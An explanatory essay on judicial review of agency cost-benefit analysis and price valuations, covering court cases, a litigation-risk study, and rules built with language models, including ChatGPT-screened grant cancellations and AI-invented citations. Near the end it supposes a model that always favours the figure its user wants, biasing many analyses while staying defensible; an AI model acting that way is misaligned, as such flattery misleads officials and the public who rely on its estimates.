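In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the government's highway safety agency had set fuel-economy standards for light trucks without putting a value on the carbon dioxide emissions they would prevent, in effect valuing them at zero. The agency argued that estimates varied too much. The appeals court in San Francisco answered that the value was "certainly not zero" and noted that the agency had priced other uncertain effects, such as congestion and noise. The statute did not require a cost-benefit analysis, but the agency had chosen to use one and had to do so consistently.

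In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the appeals court in Washington struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule partly because the commission had neither estimated one of its costs nor explained why it couldn't. The rule required companies to include some shareholders' candidates for the board in their voting materials. Companies would spend money opposing those candidates, and commenters had submitted figures from earlier contests that ran into millions of dollars. The court also faulted the commission for relying on weak studies for the benefits and leaving serious objections unanswered.

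A year later, in *National Association of Home Builders v. EPA* (2012), the same court upheld EPA's decision to end an exemption from its lead-paint rules for renovations in homes without young children or pregnant women. The builders had challenged the estimated costs and benefits. The court found the agency's explanation adequate. But in a sentence that lawyers on both sides now quote, it warned that when an agency relies on a cost-benefit analysis, "a serious flaw undermining that analysis can render the rule unreasonable".

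In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), industry groups and states pointed to an annual cost of $9.6 billion for power plants, against $4 million to $6 million in monetized benefits from reducing toxic pollutants. Including reductions in other pollutants, mainly fine particles, raised total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. EPA lost because it had treated cost as irrelevant when it first decided to regulate. The Supreme Court did not decide which benefit total to use, and it said EPA didn't have to put a dollar value on every advantage and disadvantage.

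Courts thus look mainly for missing effects and inconsistent treatment. *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* (Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, 2024) reports that Cecot and Viscusi drew a similar conclusion from 38 appeals court decisions. It also cites a later review by Bull and Ellig, in which courts rejected 57 percent of challenges to an agency's economic analysis. Where the challengers won, the court suggested that the agency had regulated too much in 44 percent of cases and too little in 56 percent, so this kind of review doesn't obviously favour more or less regulation.

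### The price of a tonne of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the dollar value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists estimate it by modelling the climate and the economy with and without the extra tonne, then discounting the difference in damage. Official values have changed with each recent administration. The table applies them to a hypothetical rule that costs $300 million and prevents ten million tonnes of emissions. The values are all for emissions in 2020, but the dollar years differ slightly.

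| Value per tonne | Source | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|
| $190 | EPA, 2023 | +$1.6 billion |
| $51 | Interim government-wide value, 2021 | +$210 million |
| $1 to $7 | First Trump administration, damage within the US only | −$290 million to −$230 million |
| None | OMB instruction since May 2025, unless a statute plainly requires a price | −$300 million |

In *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016), the first major court challenge to the social cost of carbon, the appeals court in Chicago upheld the department's use of the value. Makers of commercial refrigerators had objected that the department compared worldwide benefits with national costs, and centuries of benefits with a few decades of costs. The judges did not recalculate the figure, but they held that the department could consider it and accepted the department's answers that emissions in one country cause damage everywhere and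 that the damage lasts.

A federal judge in California rejected the lower, domestic-only approach in *California v. Bernhardt* (2020). The Interior Department had used it for methane, another greenhouse gas, when it repealed limits on leaks from oil and gas wells. The judge struck down the repeal, finding that the department had ignored the evidence behind the global estimates and that a president's order to stop using them didn't change that evidence.

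In 2022 and 2023, appeals courts in St Louis and New Orleans rejected states' direct challenges to the 2021 values because the states lacked standing. Standing requires a plaintiff to show a real injury that a court can remedy, and a number in a guidance document injures nobody until an agency uses it in a rule. A shared parameter file would presumably be protected from direct challenge for the same reason.

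EPA's refusal to put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone again raises the issue of a zero value. No court appears to have ruled on it. Legal Planet's *Is This the End of Cost-Benefit Analysis?* argues that treating uncertain benefits and uncertain costs differently is arbitrary. It also cites *Michigan*, where the Court counted harm to health as a kind of cost.

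The argument about inconsistency is stronger because the truck case closely supports it. The decision in *Michigan* depended on the words "appropriate and necessary", which don't apply to every air rule. EPA's best defence is probably that it did not rely on the cost-benefit totals when it set the limits. If a court agrees, it might never consider the missing benefits.

### Whether better analysis wins cases

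Carrigan and colleagues tested how much the quality of an analysis matters in court. They studied 126 major rules that require or forbid something, all of which agencies had proposed between 2008 and 2013 and later made final. Trained evaluators had scored the analysis for each proposed rule from 0 to 20, based on how well it covered the problem, the alternatives, the benefits and the costs. The average score was 10.7. The researchers then searched a legal database and found that for 23 of the rules, or 18 percent, a court had later invalidated at least one section of federal regulations that the rule had added or changed.

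The study used a probit regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and controlled for about twenty other features of the rules and agencies, such as a rule's length and how many meetings OIRA held about it. Overall, the quality of the analysis had no clear relationship with whether a rule survived in court. But for the 53 rules where the agency had explained how the analysis shaped its decision, each extra point of quality was associated with a 3.7 percentage-point lower chance of losing, or 10.5 percentage points for an improvement of one standard deviation (2.84 points). Explaining the analysis's role was clearly riskier than giving no explanation only when the analysis scored five or less.

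The study can't show that better analysis caused these rules to survive, since careful agencies probably do better legal work too. It counts unchallenged rules as survivors, and a court may have struck down a section for reasons unrelated to economics. The scores are for the analysis of the proposed rule, not the final one. Twenty-three defeats are few for a regression with so many controls, although the results were similar without the controls.

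If the pattern is real, it gives agencies a bad incentive, because an agency with a poor analysis may be safer publishing it without saying how the analysis was used. This might tempt an agency that had a model draft 200 pages in an afternoon, though it would be difficult under a statute that requires the agency to weigh costs.

### When a model chose the value

No court appears to have struck down or upheld a regulation because an agency used a language model to write it or choose its values. Lee reports that former officials have warned that such rules may not survive a court challenge, because agencies must reason their way to a decision and nobody can fully trace how a model reaches its output. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute made the same point about "black box" systems at a panel covered by Government Executive.

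Courts can often review a valuation without knowing how a model reached it, because they review the reasons and evidence the agency published, as they do when an economist produced it. A value from a good survey can survive even if a model found the survey. A valuation is vulnerable when the agency has only the model's output to support it.

The closest ruling is Judge Colleen McMahon's (2026) in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which considered the cancellation of more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency had screened the grants with ChatGPT, using a prompt that asked whether each project related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The staff member who wrote the prompt did not define the term and admitted he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted it. ChatGPT classified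 recordings of Boston Pops concerts and the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany as related to DEI.

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon rejected this, finding "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT". The staff had chosen the tool and written the question, and the government couldn't name one case in which staff had disagreed with an answer and kept the grant. The endowment's acting chairman, whose name was on the cancellation letters, did not know that ChatGPT had supplied the reasons.

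McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection and that the staff had no legal authority to make them. She did not decide the case on arbitrary-and-capricious grounds, and other judges do not have to follow her. But her reasoning about responsibility would apply easily to a price. Under that reasoning, an agency that publishes a model's $6 estimate is responsible for choosing that figure and must defend it.

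An official might try to supply the missing reason later, but whether that works depends mostly on when she does it. If she studies the evidence after the model's draft but before the final rule, and publishes her reason with the rule, a court will probably accept it. Judges rarely ask who thought of a number first. If the reason first appears in the government's court papers, they will normally ignore it, under a principle the Supreme Court set out in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Court let agencies expand on the reasons they had at the time, but not add new ones without making a new decision. If a model picked the $6 and nobody considered why, the agency has no earlier reason to expand on.

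### An invented source

In September 2026 several outlets reported that a federal judge had ruled against the Department of Health and Human Services over citations of studies that don't exist. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) says the false citations were in the department's invitations to apply for grants. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) says they were the basis of the department's policy on teenage pregnancy and appeared where the law required evidence. Raw Story's *Judge humiliates RFK Jr. over filing loaded with AI-generated studies* (2026) names the judge as Christopher Cooper but calls the document a legal filing, which doesn't match the other two accounts.

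A false citation won't always invalidate a rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts must disregard harmless errors, and the challenger usually has to show that the error mattered. Suppose the agency reached $6 per household by averaging three surveys that found $4, $5 and $9. If the $9 survey doesn't exist, the other two average $4.50 and the rule loses $9 million. That error is enough to overturn the rule unless the agency has another justification. If the surveys instead found $5, $6 and $7 and the $5 survey doesn't exist, removing it raises the average to $6.50. That strengthens the case for the rule, so the factory owner gains nothing by exposing the error.

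Even a harmless citation to a nonexistent study should weaken the presumption that officials did their work properly, because it is good evidence that nobody checked the citation. A judge might then allow a closer look at how the agency produced the rest of the analysis.

### What a court can order

A court that finds a serious error usually vacates the rule, which cancels it for everyone, and sends the matter back to the agency. It can also send the rule back but leave it in force. Federal judges in Washington weigh how serious the error is against the disruption that vacating would cause. Courts vacated the SEC's rule on board candidates but left the fuel-economy standards in force until the agency replaced them. After *Michigan*, the appeals court left the power-plant limits in place, and in 2016 EPA considered the cost and reached the same conclusion as before.

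The same could happen to the factory owner. If she wins because nobody at the agency chose the $6, an official can study the surveys, choose $6 for good reasons and reissue the rule. The agency will find it harder to reissue the rule with that value if she wins because $6 contradicts the evidence.

McMahon's order shows another limit of court remedies. She told the government to withdraw the cancellation letters and not to spend the money elsewhere on unlawful grounds, but she did not order it to pay the grants immediately.

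Courts may soon find it harder to vacate a rule for everyone. The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the Administrative Procedure Act allows them to do so, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If the Court rules that it doesn't, judges might exempt only the person who sued. That would help a factory owner challenging a rule, but it makes little sense for someone harmed by the repeal of an air standard, because a court can't limit cleaner air to one plaintiff.

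### Whether courts are a sufficient check

The case for relying on courts is that a lawsuit can uncover facts that no form or inventory reveals. In the humanities case, the government first produced 27 documents as the complete record, and none mentioned ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered it to search again, it produced about 3,700 more. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports that two staff members described the method in depositions made public in March 2026. The threat of exposure presumably makes some agencies more careful.

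But that case took 13 months from the cancellations to the final ruling, and the plaintiffs had the support of national associations and experienced lawyers. Challenges to rules also rarely include depositions, since courts normally accept the agency's record as complete.

The cost of suing also favours challengers who each have a lot at stake. If the wetland rule's $300 million cost falls equally on 100 factories, each stands to lose $3 million and can afford to pay an economist $100,000. The wetland is worth $60 million in total but only $6 to each household, so no household will hire an economist. Environmental groups bring some challenges on households' behalf, but they can't contest every rule.

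Some people can't challenge a valuation in court because they lack standing. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court denied standing to people who cared about endangered animals abroad but had no definite plans to see them again. A woman in Ohio who would pay to protect a distant whale population therefore probably can't sue over the value an agency assigns to it, even though economists count her willingness to pay. Someone who regularly watches those whales might be able to sue.

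Deference to agencies is the most serious limit on court challenges to valuations produced by models. Courts let agencies choose between reasonable estimates, especially on technical questions. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended their deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but not to agencies' judgements about evidence. If respectable surveys support both $4 and $6, a court will usually accept either, provided the agency responds to objections. A model that always favours the figure its user wants could therefore bias a hundred analyses while keeping every number defensible. Courts catch zero values and contradictions fairly well, but an agency needs its own tests to find this bias.

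Challengers can use models too, which should reduce the inequality somewhat. A small group that can't afford an economist can have a model rebuild the agency's spreadsheet and recalculate net benefits for every published price of a wetland. Whoever signs the comment still has to check the work. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers for six months over briefs that contained AI-invented material and citations they had not checked, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*. A commenter won't face suspension, but citing one false study gives the agency an easy reason to dismiss the rest of the comment.

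Judges make such mistakes as well. On October 22, 2026, the appeals court in New Orleans cancelled an injunction and moved the case to another judge because orders by the first judge, Henry Wingate, had cited invented parties, invented quotations and a case that doesn't exist (Robinson 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). Wingate had acknowledged a year earlier that a law clerk used an AI tool to draft one of the orders. Lawyers have a strong incentive to check every citation in a ruling against them, but few people have the same incentive to check the source of a price in an appendix.
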